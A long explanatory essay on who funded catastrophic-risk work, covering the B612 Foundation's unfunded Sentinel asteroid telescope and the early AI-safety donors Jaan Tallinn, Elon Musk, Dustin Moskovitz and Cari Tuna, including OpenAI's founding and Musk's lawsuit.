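NASA never agreed to pay B612 anything. NASA officials signed a "nonreimbursable" Space Act Agreement in May 2012, and Lu signed in June. Under NASA's sample clause for such agreements, no funds pass between the parties and each pays for its own participation. NASA was to provide expert advice and the use of its deep-space antennas after launch, and B612 would send its asteroid observations to the international clearing house for such data. Some accounts describe the agreement as $30 million of funding, and others call it unfunded. Scientific American's *NASA Drops Partnership with Private Asteroid Hunt* explained that the $30 million was an estimate of what NASA's help would have been worth.

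B612's accounts fit this reading. Its total income in 2013 was $1.6 million, and its 2015 tax return shows no government grants.

Under the agreement's timetable, B612 was to start its contract with the builder, Ball Aerospace, in November 2012, complete two design reviews in 2013 and 2014, and launch in December 2016. B612 and Ball announced a contract in October 2012, but NASA later said that Sentinel had missed every development milestone. In August 2015, NASA told B612 that it was ending the agreement. *NASA Terminates Space Act Agreement with B612 Foundation for Sentinel Spacecraft* reports a NASA spokesman as saying that B612 had not begun Sentinel's development and that NASA could no longer afford to reserve funds for its own share of the work. B612 replied that fundraising was going well but was hard and taking longer than expected.

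### What B612 raised

B612 needed $30 million to $40 million a year to stay on schedule. ProPublica's *B612 Foundation*, a collection of the charity's tax filings, shows the size of the shortfall.

| Year | Gifts recorded | Total spending | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $1.20 million | $1.08 million | B612 announces Sentinel |
| 2013 | $1.62 million | $1.56 million | A meteor explodes over Chelyabinsk, Russia |
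| 2014 | $4.19 million | $1.37 million | Second design review due |
| 2015 | $0.69 million | $1.21 million | NASA ends the agreement |
| 2016 | $1.89 million | $0.90 million | Original launch date |
| 2017 | $2.31 million | $2.18 million | B612 has given up Sentinel |

The gifts come to $11.9 million, or 2.6% of Sentinel's price. Recorded gifts jumped in 2014 and fell in 2015 partly because charities record a pledge when the donor makes it. Siviq's *B612 Foundation*, which reproduces the 2015 return, shows that donors still owed $1.87 million at the start of that year and $0.73 million at the end. Donors therefore probably paid closer to $1.8 million than to $0.7 million in 2015.

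In February 2013, an undetected asteroid less than 20 metres wide exploded, blowing out windows across the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injuring more than 1,000 people. The explosion should have greatly helped B612's fundraising, but gifts that year rose by only about $420,000. Some of the 2014 pledges may also have been a delayed response, but even in its best year B612 raised less than a seventh of the annual minimum.

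Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of American donors, listed the William Bowes Foundation, Google.org and leaders of major Silicon Valley companies among the sources B612 was approaching, along with matching funds from Google and Microsoft. It gave no amounts. Bowes was a venture capitalist who had helped start the biotechnology company Amgen. Matching funds usually mean that a company added to gifts its employees had made, so they are weak evidence of what executives thought about asteroids.

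These donors have left almost no public explanation of their gifts, and the reasons on record come from the people who asked for the money. Lu said it would be embarrassing for humanity to suffer a major impact because nobody had done anything, a line he credited to the astronomer Neil deGrasse Tyson. He also compared Sentinel to the maps of Magellan and Lewis and Clark, which suggests he expected some donors to care more about exploration than danger.

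### What replaced Sentinel

By 2017 B612 had dropped Sentinel and was working on cheaper ways to find asteroids, including synthetic tracking, which it had begun to study in 2015. In a long exposure, a faint moving asteroid smears into a streak and disappears into the background. Synthetic tracking instead uses many short exposures. A computer shifts each one to follow a possible path and adds them together, so the light of an asteroid on that path builds up in one spot. B612 hoped this would let small telescopes do some of the work of a large one.

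The foundation then turned mainly to software, under the name Asteroid Institute, with Lu as director. Astronomers normally need several images of the same patch of sky on one night to recognise a new asteroid. The institute's software can link single points of light from different nights by testing which ones fit a common orbit around the Sun, so it can find asteroids in old images that astronomers took for other purposes. In 2022 the institute announced about 100 asteroids discovered this way.

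This smaller ambition suited B612's donors better. The foundation raised $20 million from 2018 to 2024, including $5.5 million in 2024, its best year ever. By then, its highest-paid employee was the head of software engineering.

NASA took over the idea of a space telescope in 2019, when it decided to build NEO Surveyor. This is a version of NASA's own NEOCam proposal, which had competed for funding since 2006 and lost again in early 2017. Like Sentinel, it has a half-metre infrared telescope, which will work from a point about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth in the direction of the Sun. In 2022 NASA committed to a cost of $1.2 billion and a launch by mid-2028. Sentinel's $450 million looks optimistic by comparison, although delays and NASA's way of working account for some of the difference.

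Public spending on asteroids grew over the same period. NASA's budget for finding them rose from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014). The 2014 budget alone was larger than everything B612 raised from 2011 to 2024. In 2022 planetary defence received $142.7 million, $55 million more than NASA had requested. By the mid-2020s NASA was requesting about $250 million a year, most of it for NEO Surveyor.

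Two donors with technology fortunes did help pay for a major asteroid-finding telescope, though finding asteroids was only one of its purposes. In January 2008 Charles Simonyi, who had led the development of Microsoft Word and Excel, gave $20 million through his foundation to a planned observatory in Chile, and Bill Gates gave $10 million. Now called the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, it released its first images in 2025. It photographs the whole southern sky every few nights and should find more asteroids than all earlier surveys combined. The US government paid most of the total cost, but the gifts let the project start making its 8.4-metre mirror years before the government approved construction.

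Neither Simonyi nor Gates presented his gift mainly as protection against asteroids. Simonyi listed dangerous asteroids among the subjects the telescope might help explain, after dark energy, dark matter and the origin of the Milky Way. The data attracted Gates, who said that astronomy with such a telescope would become a matter of writing software.

### Why the money did not come

Sentinel was hard to fund less because of its cost than because it would be useless unless B612 raised nearly all the money. Donors can afford sums of this size, and Franklin Antonio's bequest to the SETI Institute would have covered almost half of Sentinel's cost. The Allen Telescope Array can search with a fraction of its planned dishes, and a museum can open one wing first, but a spacecraft has to be complete before it can launch. The first donor to give $50 million would have risked getting nothing for it.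 Simonyi and Gates faced much less of this risk, because their money bought a mirror and a government was likely to pay for the rest of the telescope.

B612 was also very small for such a large campaign. In 2015 it had eight employees, used no professional fundraisers and spent $174,000 on raising money. Its leaders had run space missions, but a donor could reasonably doubt that it would raise the other $440 million.

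Donors also had good reason to expect the government to pay. Congress had already ordered NASA to find these asteroids, and NASA was planning a rival telescope. The planetary scientist Richard Binzel told Scientific American that he admired the Sentinel team but that the problem needed a space agency. The government did later fund NASA's telescope, as the donors who waited had expected.

However, NASA was also waiting for Sentinel. When Congress pressed its administrator, Charles Bolden, about asteroids in 2013, he answered that B612 was "doing what we need to do". Timothy Swindle of the University of Arizona complained in Scientific American's *Private-Sector Plan to Spot Earth-Threatening Asteroids Struggles to Launch* that if Sentinel could not fly, it was only a distraction. Mark Sykes, who worked on NEOCam, said after the agreement ended that the promise of "something for free" had kept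 NASA from making a critical investment. Sykes had an interest in saying so, and Sentinel can't have been the only obstacle, because NASA took another four years to commit to NEOCam. But Bolden's answer shows that the promise of private money gave NASA an excuse to wait.

Politicians of both parties funded the $324.5 million Dimorphos test, and Axios' *Who's really spending longtermist billions* argued that philanthropists never would have. The article used the mission to challenge longtermist donors' belief that rich individuals must protect the planet because politicians cannot see past the next election. This is a fair point about asteroids, but Congress may find asteroid defence unusually easy to support, because no lobby opposes it and the law sets NASA a target that anyone can check.

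The low yearly risk may also have discouraged donors. The inspector general's report cites NASA estimates that an asteroid wider than 140 metres hits Earth about once in 5,000 years, and one like Tunguska's once in 250 to 500. If ground surveys would have taken 40 years longer than Sentinel, the chance of a 140-metre impact during the delay was about 0.8%, and most of the Earth's surface is ocean or thinly populated. A 2010 study by the National Research Council estimated that impacts kill roughly 100 people a year on average. Astronomers had also already found most of the asteroids that could threaten civilisation, so donors who worried mainly about extinction had less reason to fund Sentinel. Open Philanthropy looked into asteroid detection but did not make it one of its main causes. However, few donors calculate like this, and the chance of a Tunguska-sized impact over the same 40 years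 was roughly 8% to 16%, which is not negligible even if Sentinel would have found only some of the asteroids of that size.

A museum also gives its donor more to show for the money, but this probably mattered less than the risk of paying for a spacecraft that would never fly. A museum donor gets a name over the door and an opening night, while Sentinel would have flown up to 170 million miles away and, if all went well, found no asteroid due to hit Earth. James Lick, who paid for a Californian observatory in the 1870s, wanted a legacy and is buried under its telescope. B612 could have offered similar recognition by naming Sentinel after a donor, as Rubin's builders named their telescope after Simonyi.

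### Suspicions about the advocates

Critics have mostly been suspicious of the scientists who promote asteroid defence. In *Colliding Worlds* (2007), Felicity Mellor, who studies science communication at Imperial College London, connected the subject to weapons research. She argued that a small group of astronomers had promoted the impact threat since the 1980s and had met repeatedly with scientists from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's "Star Wars" plan to shoot down missiles from space. In her view, whether or not the astronomers wanted weapons in space, they told a story that led to them, because it had technology saving the world from a threat in the sky.

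In January 1992, a NASA official held a workshop on asteroid defence at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. The official invited many former colleagues from the weapons laboratories but only a few astronomers. Time's *Look Out* reported that scientists at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, proposed using Star Wars technology and rockets against asteroids and comets. The Cold War had just ended, and these laboratories needed new work.

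But the two groups wanted different things. Carl Sagan and Edward Teller, a principal designer of the hydrogen bomb, both favoured defending the Earth against asteroids. According to *Skeptic*, Sagan saw the danger as a reason to explore space, while Teller saw it as a reason to build bigger bombs. Sagan had also campaigned publicly against Star Wars, and he worried that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, argues that asteroids would make poor weapons for most potential users. An attacker would have to find a suitable asteroid and steer it for years while other countries could watch, and the states capable of this already have missiles.

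Mellor's argument explains the early history of the field better than it explains B612. The gravity tractor was meant to deflect asteroids without nuclear explosions, and Sentinel was a telescope whose data B612 planned to make public. Her article appeared five years before B612 announced Sentinel, so it offers no evidence about why anyone gave to the project. The Chelyabinsk explosion has since made it harder to treat the threat as mainly a story, though it does not show how much to spend on defence.

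Others might suspect a commercial motive. Two months before B612's announcement, Planetary Resources, whose investors included Simonyi and Google's Larry Page, said it would mine asteroids. A map of half a million asteroids would help such a company. B612 said it had no connection with Planetary Resources, though it supported its aims. But prospectors would have got the map free in any case, and Simonyi had given to the Chilean telescope four years earlier. Ball Aerospace had a more direct interest. Harold Reitsema, a former Ball director, had presented a very similar $600 million telescope to the National Research Council in 2009 and then became Sentinel's mission director. Ball clearly wanted to build such a telescope, but it was also NEOCam's prime contractor and did not need B612 for that.

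## AI risk: the first large gifts, from Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk

Research on AI risk could begin with one salary, whereas Sentinel needed nearly all of its $450 million before it could find any asteroids. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who was then 20, founded the Singularity Institute with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, a couple with an internet business. At first he hoped to build a superintelligent machine himself. According to *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, he expected that the first machine able to improve itself would potentially have nearly absolute physical power over the world, so the outcome would depend on whether its makers had given it goals that were good for people. The institute later gave up building AI to work on the mathematics of controlling it, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence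 Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley.

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was MIRI's best-known early donor. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, his foundation gave the institute $1.6 million, more than MIRI's whole budget for 2014. Thiel also invested in DeepMind, a London company that wanted to build general AI. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce DeepMind's founders to Thiel, their first funder.

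Thiel has since turned against the cause. In private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025, he said that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, and he gave Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples. He worries that fear of catastrophe will lead people to accept a world government. The early Singularity Institute promised a great leap in technology as well as warning about it, so Thiel may have donated because of the promise and never shared Yudkowsky's fear.

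### How Tallinn became a donor

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer born in 1972, helped create the file-sharing service Kazaa and then Skype. In 2009 he read Yudkowsky's essays and met him in California. After they talked for about four hours, Tallinn gave the institute $5,000, and by 2019 his gifts to it had passed $600,000. He was therefore already worried about AI when he became an early investor in DeepMind, which was founded in 2010, although *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) traces his concern to that investment.

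In 2012 Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University, with an initial gift of nearly $200,000. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts and became a prominent donor to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He chose recipients without first surveying the world for the best ones. In comments on *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview*, he wrote that when he became interested, almost everyone who knew anything about the subject lived around San Francisco or worked at the Oxford institute, so he found his collaborators there.

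Tallinn has said that he gives to prevent AI from destroying humanity. Popular Science added a more personal interest, reporting that he expects to live for "many, many years" if AI doesn't kill everyone first. Someone who expects to live that long has more to lose from extinction than most people. But very little of his money goes to longevity.

In 2020 Tallinn pledged that each year for five years he would fund grants worth at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Kahn reported that Tallinn kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency, so the pledge would rise and fall with his fortune. In 2024 the lowest price was $2,100, which committed him to $42 million. He funded $51 million of grants, plus $2 million for administration and software.

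### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides the money

Much of Tallinn's giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began making grants in 2019. It uses a method called the S-process, where the S stands for simulation. Tallinn developed it with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka, as the fund explains in *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. A round works like this:

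1. A charity or company fills in a form, which also requests a "speculation grant", a small advance. People chosen by Tallinn or the fund's advisers decide on these advances, and an application normally needs one to enter the round.
2. Several "recommenders" read the applications. For each one they enter how much good the first dollar would do, the total at which another dollar would do none, and how steeply the value falls in between.
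3. They read each other's notes, discuss them and revise their numbers.
4. Tallinn studies the notes and recordings of the discussions, then enters the same kind of numbers for each recommender, showing how much he values letting that person allocate another dollar.
5. Software hands out the budget in slices of $1,000. Each slice goes to the recommender Tallinn currently values most, and then to the application that this recommender currently values most.
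6. Tallinn can adjust the results, and he has the final say.

Suppose a recommender values the first dollar to one laboratory at 10 and the first dollar to another at 6. The value of each further dollar to the first laboratory falls in a straight line, reaching zero at $100,000. The first laboratory gets all the money until it has $40,000. Its next dollar is then also worth 6, and the two laboratories begin to share the money.

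The recommenders never vote, so one enthusiast can fund a project that the others ignore. MIRI's 2025 grant is an example. That year, six recommenders worked on the main track, three on a fairness track and three on a freedom track. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the fund's list of results, shows $1,607,000 for MIRI. The freedom track recommended $1,561,000 of this, the main track $46,000 and the fairness track nothing.

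Two of the main-track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI. In an earlier round, recommenders with a conflict of interest could not discuss the group involved or give it money. A rule like that stops people from paying themselves, but in such a small field they still judge their friends and rivals. All but $215,000 of the fund's money for MIRI was a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. The fund introduced these pledges in 2025 partly to make its recipients less dependent on it.

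The yearly totals below combine the rounds in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* with the 2025 results and the estimate for 2026.

| Year | Total for the year's rounds |
|---|---|
| 2019 (last quarter) | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | $34.9 million |
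| 2026 | $20–40 million (estimate) |

The completed rounds total about $146 million. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* reports a similar figure, $150 million for more than 300 projects. Other donors contributed to some early rounds, but Tallinn gave the most.

The fund had expected to distribute $10–20 million in 2025. Its final recommendations came to $34.33 million, and advances that exceeded the recommended amounts brought the expected payout to $34.92 million. About $9.7 million of this was matching pledges, so the sum paid could be smaller. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorted the 89 recipients by their work and classified 86% of the money as going to AI and 7% to biosecurity.

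For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned a main round, with an announcement due in September, and three smaller rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with announcements due by the end of November. It added these three subjects to reach groups that earlier rounds had passed over.

Tallinn delegates a great deal through this system, but he sets how much weight each recommender gets. The three freedom-track recommenders had a planned budget of $2–4 million in 2025 but directed $13.99 million, nearly as much as the six on the main track. The fairness-track recommenders directed $1.8 million, less than planned. The recommenders' own estimates of the applications account for part of the difference, but the totals probably also reflect whose judgement Tallinn preferred.

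### Tallinn's shares in AI companies

Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and sat on its board. In 2021 he led the first large funding round of Anthropic, which was started by former OpenAI staff who wanted to put more weight on safety. Longterm Wiki lists him as an observer on Anthropic's board. He put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. He told Semafor that he wanted "to displace money that doesn’t care". He thought that if someone was going to own part of an AI company, it should be a person who had concerns about the technology and could press those concerns on the founders.

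He has also defended the investments online. He says critics are wrong to imply, as they usually do, that AI would arrive much later or not at all without his money. He describes his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety.

If a company wants to raise a fixed sum, Tallinn's investment leaves less room for people indifferent to the danger, but his argument is weaker if they invest in a rival instead. It also works only while the sums are small. One rich individual could matter in Anthropic's 2021 round, which raised $124 million, but AI companies now raise tens of billions of dollars at a time, and no philanthropist can displace much of that.

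Tallinn said a different objection, from functional decision theory, was a fair criticism and that he was open to improving his policy. The theory holds that people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. Each worried investor may be right that refusing alone would change nothing. But if all of them refused, a company that recruits staff and wins goodwill through its reputation for caution might find both harder.

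The conflict-of-interest charge against Tallinn concerns his grants as well as his investments. In 2025 his fund recommended $548,000 for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which rates companies' safety practices. Tallinn, an Anthropic shareholder, was therefore helping to pay people who judge Anthropic and its competitors. Critics within effective altruism worry that such financial ties could lead people to go easy on Anthropic, attack OpenAI harder, or favour rules that suit Anthropic. Investors may also find it awkward to criticise a company they have publicly backed. One critic suggested that Tallinn publish his concerns about a start-up before investing in it.

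The grants don't look like an attempt to protect his shares. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence everywhere, which would be disastrous for Anthropic as a business. Tallinn also signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter calling on all laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. However, a charity that depends on him might soften its criticism without being asked, and a list of grants would not show that.

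Tallinn's gifts to Faculty, a London AI firm, were odder because his investment company held just under 9% of it. In 2018 and 2020 he gave the firm cryptocurrency then worth about $750,000 for safety research, including work on bias and on making AI decisions easier to understand. He said that methods for explaining a medical system might also make it safer to deploy something smarter than people. He acknowledged that giving cryptocurrency avoided capital gains tax, which would have left less to give. The gifts may have helped his shares a little, since the firm could use them to hire experts, but buying more shares would have been a more obvious way to profit.

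### Musk's $10 million

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had helped found less than a year earlier. Musk had been warning about AI since the previous summer, when he read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and wrote that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The gift followed a conference in Puerto Rico at which AI researchers discussed how to keep AI beneficial. Musk said he gave the money because leading researchers had said safety mattered and he agreed with them.

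The institute awarded the first $7 million, from Musk and Open Philanthropy, through an open competition. Nearly 300 teams applied, outside experts reviewed the proposals, and 37 groups won grants that July, averaging about $190,000 each. *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer* (Vanian, 2015) describes one project on who should pay for harm caused by self-driving cars and other autonomous machines. Another project aimed to make AI systems explain their decisions, so that a person could discover, for example, that a profitable trading program was breaking the law.

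Other teams studied how a machine could learn what people want by watching them, how to keep weapons under meaningful human control, and how AI would affect the economy. MIRI received a grant for research on keeping very capable systems aligned with human values. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a centre on AI policy run jointly by Oxford and Cambridge.

Daniel Dewey, who oversaw the programme, compared the researchers to safety engineers at a nuclear power station, who stop the reactor from blowing up while their colleagues make it more efficient. He said technology companies were already paying for the efficiency work.

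Musk's giving in 2015 fits his stated fear well. He let outsiders choose the projects, and most of the winners were academics with no connection to his companies. Only a small part of the programme dealt with liability, where a sceptic could say that Tesla would benefit from clearer law on self-driving cars. A gift from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin later made the institute far richer.

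### OpenAI as a charity

Musk's next gift did much more to shape AI. In December 2015 he, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that would do non-commercial research and share it widely. Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. Lashinsky (2015), in *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, reported that the founders expected to spend up to $1 billion, slowly at first. He also relayed a colleague's complaint that the project had many famous technologists but no policymakers or consumer advocates. Thiel was among the donors.

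Altman and Brockman had been thinking of announcing about $100 million in funding. In an email that OpenAI published in 2024, Musk told them to use a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He suggested $1 billion and offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide.

Musk paid about 4% of the announced sum. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his contribution at $38 million, while The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* puts it at roughly $44 million between 2015 and 2017. OpenAI says it raised more than $90 million from other donors, so the charity received about an eighth of the announced sum in total. Open Philanthropy became one of those donors in 2017.

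Musk wanted OpenAI to be a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind and employed many of the best researchers. Altman had made a similar argument when he proposed the laboratory to Musk in May 2015, writing that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk has also often said that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called him a "speciesist" for preferring humans to machines. According to The Spectator, Altman has said that Yudkowsky, who thought that careless builders would kill everyone, was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky had therefore helped to bring about two of the leading AI companies.

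By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars, far more than donations were likely to raise. They discussed adding a for-profit company, and OpenAI says Musk asked for a majority of its shares, control of the board and the job of chief executive. It says he also withheld money during the talks, and that the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries. In early 2018 Musk proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla. Altman, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever refused, and Musk left the board. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, with Microsoft as the main investor.

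### What the lawsuit revealed

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity he had funded. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, which turned its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI called him a competitor with a grudge. He had already founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and is now part of his rocket company SpaceX.

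The case produced private documents that damaged both sides. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that jurors heard about Brockman's personal journal. In entries from 2017, which became public before the trial, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. He also wrote that it would be wrong to take the non-profit from Musk and convert it without him. OpenAI said Musk's lawyers had quoted the entries out of context. Even so, the entries show that Brockman was thinking about his own fortune while OpenAI was still purely a charity.

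In OpenAI's account of the same talks, Musk accepted the need for a for-profit company and objected only when he could not control it. OpenAI also says he told the others that he needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars. His motive can't be inferred from these demands, because he might have asked for the same control whether he wanted to own powerful AI or thought that only he could be trusted with it. But the demands weaken his claim that he sued simply to defend a charitable purpose, because a merger with Tesla would have ended OpenAI's independence as a charity more completely than the structure he attacked.

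After three weeks of testimony in Oakland, the nine jurors took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims on 18 May 2026, finding that he had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, so his August 2024 suit could cover only harm after August 2021 and August 2022 respectively. Musk said he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, but OpenAI argued that someone so closely involved in its early years should have known sooner. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it.

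The verdict therefore does not settle anyone's motives. The jurors considered neither whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission nor its defence of "unclean hands", which Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* describes as a claim that Musk had tried to hire away OpenAI's employees for a rival business. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a commentary from the University of Western Australia, likewise calls the verdict "a statement about timing, not purpose".

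Each side kept attributing motives to the other. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity and that the only question was when they did it. He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, though Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal might be difficult.

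The companies are also fighting a second case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets by hiring xAI staff. A San Francisco judge dismissed it in June 2026, finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former engineer to steal trade secrets, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). By late July, xAI had appealed and OpenAI had countersued for "unlawful harassment", according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. The commercial rivalry makes Musk's later statements about OpenAI weaker evidence of why he gave to it in 2015, when he had no AI company of his own.

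### Two defences of investing in AI

In June 2014 Musk told CNBC that he had invested in AI companies, including DeepMind, to keep an eye on what they were doing, not to make a return. Watching gave him little influence, and Google had already bought DeepMind by then. With OpenAI he went further and wanted to build a better competitor. He gave the same reasoning for xAI in July 2023, saying that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that since a pause was unrealistic, he would try to build it well.

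That reasoning can justify any number of new laboratories. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, and Musk started xAI after falling out with OpenAI too. Each new company added to the competition. Musk also signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, about two weeks after he registered xAI in Nevada. He may have sincerely wanted everyone to stop and expected that they wouldn't, but a pause would also have given xAI time to catch up.

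Tallinn signed the same letter while holding a stake in a company that was already among the leading AI developers, so a pause was more likely to cost him money. He has generally bought minority stakes, let other people choose many of his grants, and kept giving year after year. He gave $51 million in 2024, which by most estimates is more than Musk gave OpenAI in total, and it came from a much smaller fortune. Kahn cited an estimate of $900 million for Tallinn's wealth in 2019. Musk is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and his known gifts to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 and to OpenAI come to well under 0.1% of that.

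Tallinn tried to steer AI companies by investing in them, but told Semafor in 2023 that "Plan A failed". He also complained that people who were privately worried about AI avoided any public step that would deal with the problem.

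## Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna: choosing causes by comparison

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna paid staff to compare causes in writing, including asteroid detection and AI, whereas Jaan Tallinn found his causes through people he met. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later Asana, which makes project management software. Tuna was a reporter at The Wall Street Journal when she met Moskovitz on a blind date in 2009. Two years later she left journalism to work on giving the fortune away.

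According to Forbes India, Tuna spent a year interviewing hundreds of experts, many of whom told her to fund whatever she was passionate about. She ignored that advice. She reasoned that most donors are comparatively rich and healthy, so if they follow their own experience, they will miss some of the best chances to help people who are neither.

The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, leaves the choice of nearly all its grants to Coefficient Giving, a separate organisation that Tuna chairs. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, writes in Stanford Social Innovation Review that it began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a non-profit that looks for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar. The organisation became independent of GiveWell in 2017 under the name Open Philanthropy. It took its current name in November 2025 because it wanted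 to work for other donors too.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Tuna chooses causes by asking how many people a problem affects, how many others are already working on it, and whether philanthropy could make real progress. Her staff call these importance, neglectedness and tractability. She thinks the choice of cause matters more than the choice of charity. As an extreme example, Otis Reid, who runs the organisation's health programmes, told Forbes India that a mediocre malaria charity in sub-Saharan Africa will save more lives than the best charity for a very obscure disease in America.

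The three questions fit together as factors of one product:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{share of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{share of problem solved}}{\text{\% rise in funding}} \times \frac{\text{\% rise in funding}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

The three factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness. Neglectedness matters because an extra $1 million doubles the funding of a field that has $1 million, but adds only 0.1% to a field that has $1 billion. Because the factors are multiplied together, a very low score on one can rule out a cause that does well on the other two.

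In global health, the staff convert benefits into disability-adjusted life years, which measure healthy life lost to illness and early death. To qualify, a grant must do as much good per dollar as giving $2,000 to an American who earns $50,000 a year. Charities can meet this standard because a few dollars' worth of bed nets or vitamins can help a poor child enormously.

Coefficient Giving aims to divide money across causes so that one more dollar would do about the same good in any of its funds. Berger described this rule in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), but added that the organisation now had to look beyond it. Some of its best grants went to projects that did not exist until its staff recruited a founder, so comparing existing options would never have found them.

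### Asteroids and AI under the same test

A month after the Chelyabinsk explosion, Open Philanthropy (2013) applied the same test to asteroids in a short review, asking what the problem was, what a donor could do about it and who else was working on it.

On importance, surveys had already ruled out most of the danger. Before them, asteroids were expected to kill an average of more than 1,000 people a year, nearly all in rare impacts by asteroids large enough to ruin harvests worldwide. Astronomers had since found most of these large asteroids, and NASA believed it had found every one above 10 kilometres, the size that probably killed the dinosaurs. In 2010, with many of these asteroids found, the National Research Council estimated the toll at about 100 deaths a year. Alan Harris, the scientist behind that figure, had since lowered it to 64.

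Asteroids did well on tractability. A donor could help pay for the B612 Foundation's $450 million Sentinel telescope or lobby a government to build one, though the reviewers had no idea what the lobbying would cost. The review also cited a talk in which Harris estimated that about 16 more years of searching would cut the toll from 64 deaths a year to 33 for roughly $1 billion, or about $2 million per death avoided. This somewhat overstates the cost, since a catalogue stays useful after the search ends. If the lower toll lasted a century, the cost per death avoided would be nearer $320,000. Malaria nets save a life for about $4,000, according to a GiveWell estimate that the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use as a benchmark in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*.

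The cause was only partly neglected. NASA was getting about $20 million a year for the search when it needed $50 million, but Congress had set the target and was paying attention. After Chelyabinsk, two Democrats on the House space subcommittee called for more money, and the Republican committee chairman announced a hearing. Open Philanthropy ended its review with open questions and no verdict, but its findings suggest why asteroids did not become a priority.

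The comparison led to almost the opposite conclusion for AI. In its 2014 survey of global catastrophic risks, Open Philanthropy guessed, "with very limited confidence", that new technology was significantly more dangerous than nature and that the danger would grow. The argument, which it took from Nick Bostrom, is that humans have survived asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so these are unlikely to kill everyone in the next hundred, but there is no such record for inventions that do not exist yet.

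AI risk was also far more neglected. As late as 2020, Greaves and MacAskill could find only one major foundation that treated it as a key area, Open Philanthropy itself, which was spending less than $30 million a year on it.

AI risk was weakest on tractability, because nobody could show which research would make advanced AI safer. Open Philanthropy therefore funded people and institutions that could respond to many possible futures, rather than committing to one line of research. Berger, who then worked on health and American policy, writes that he at first doubted that AI was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. By March 2026 he largely agreed with them, because people who expected rapid progress in AI had predicted it much better than he had.

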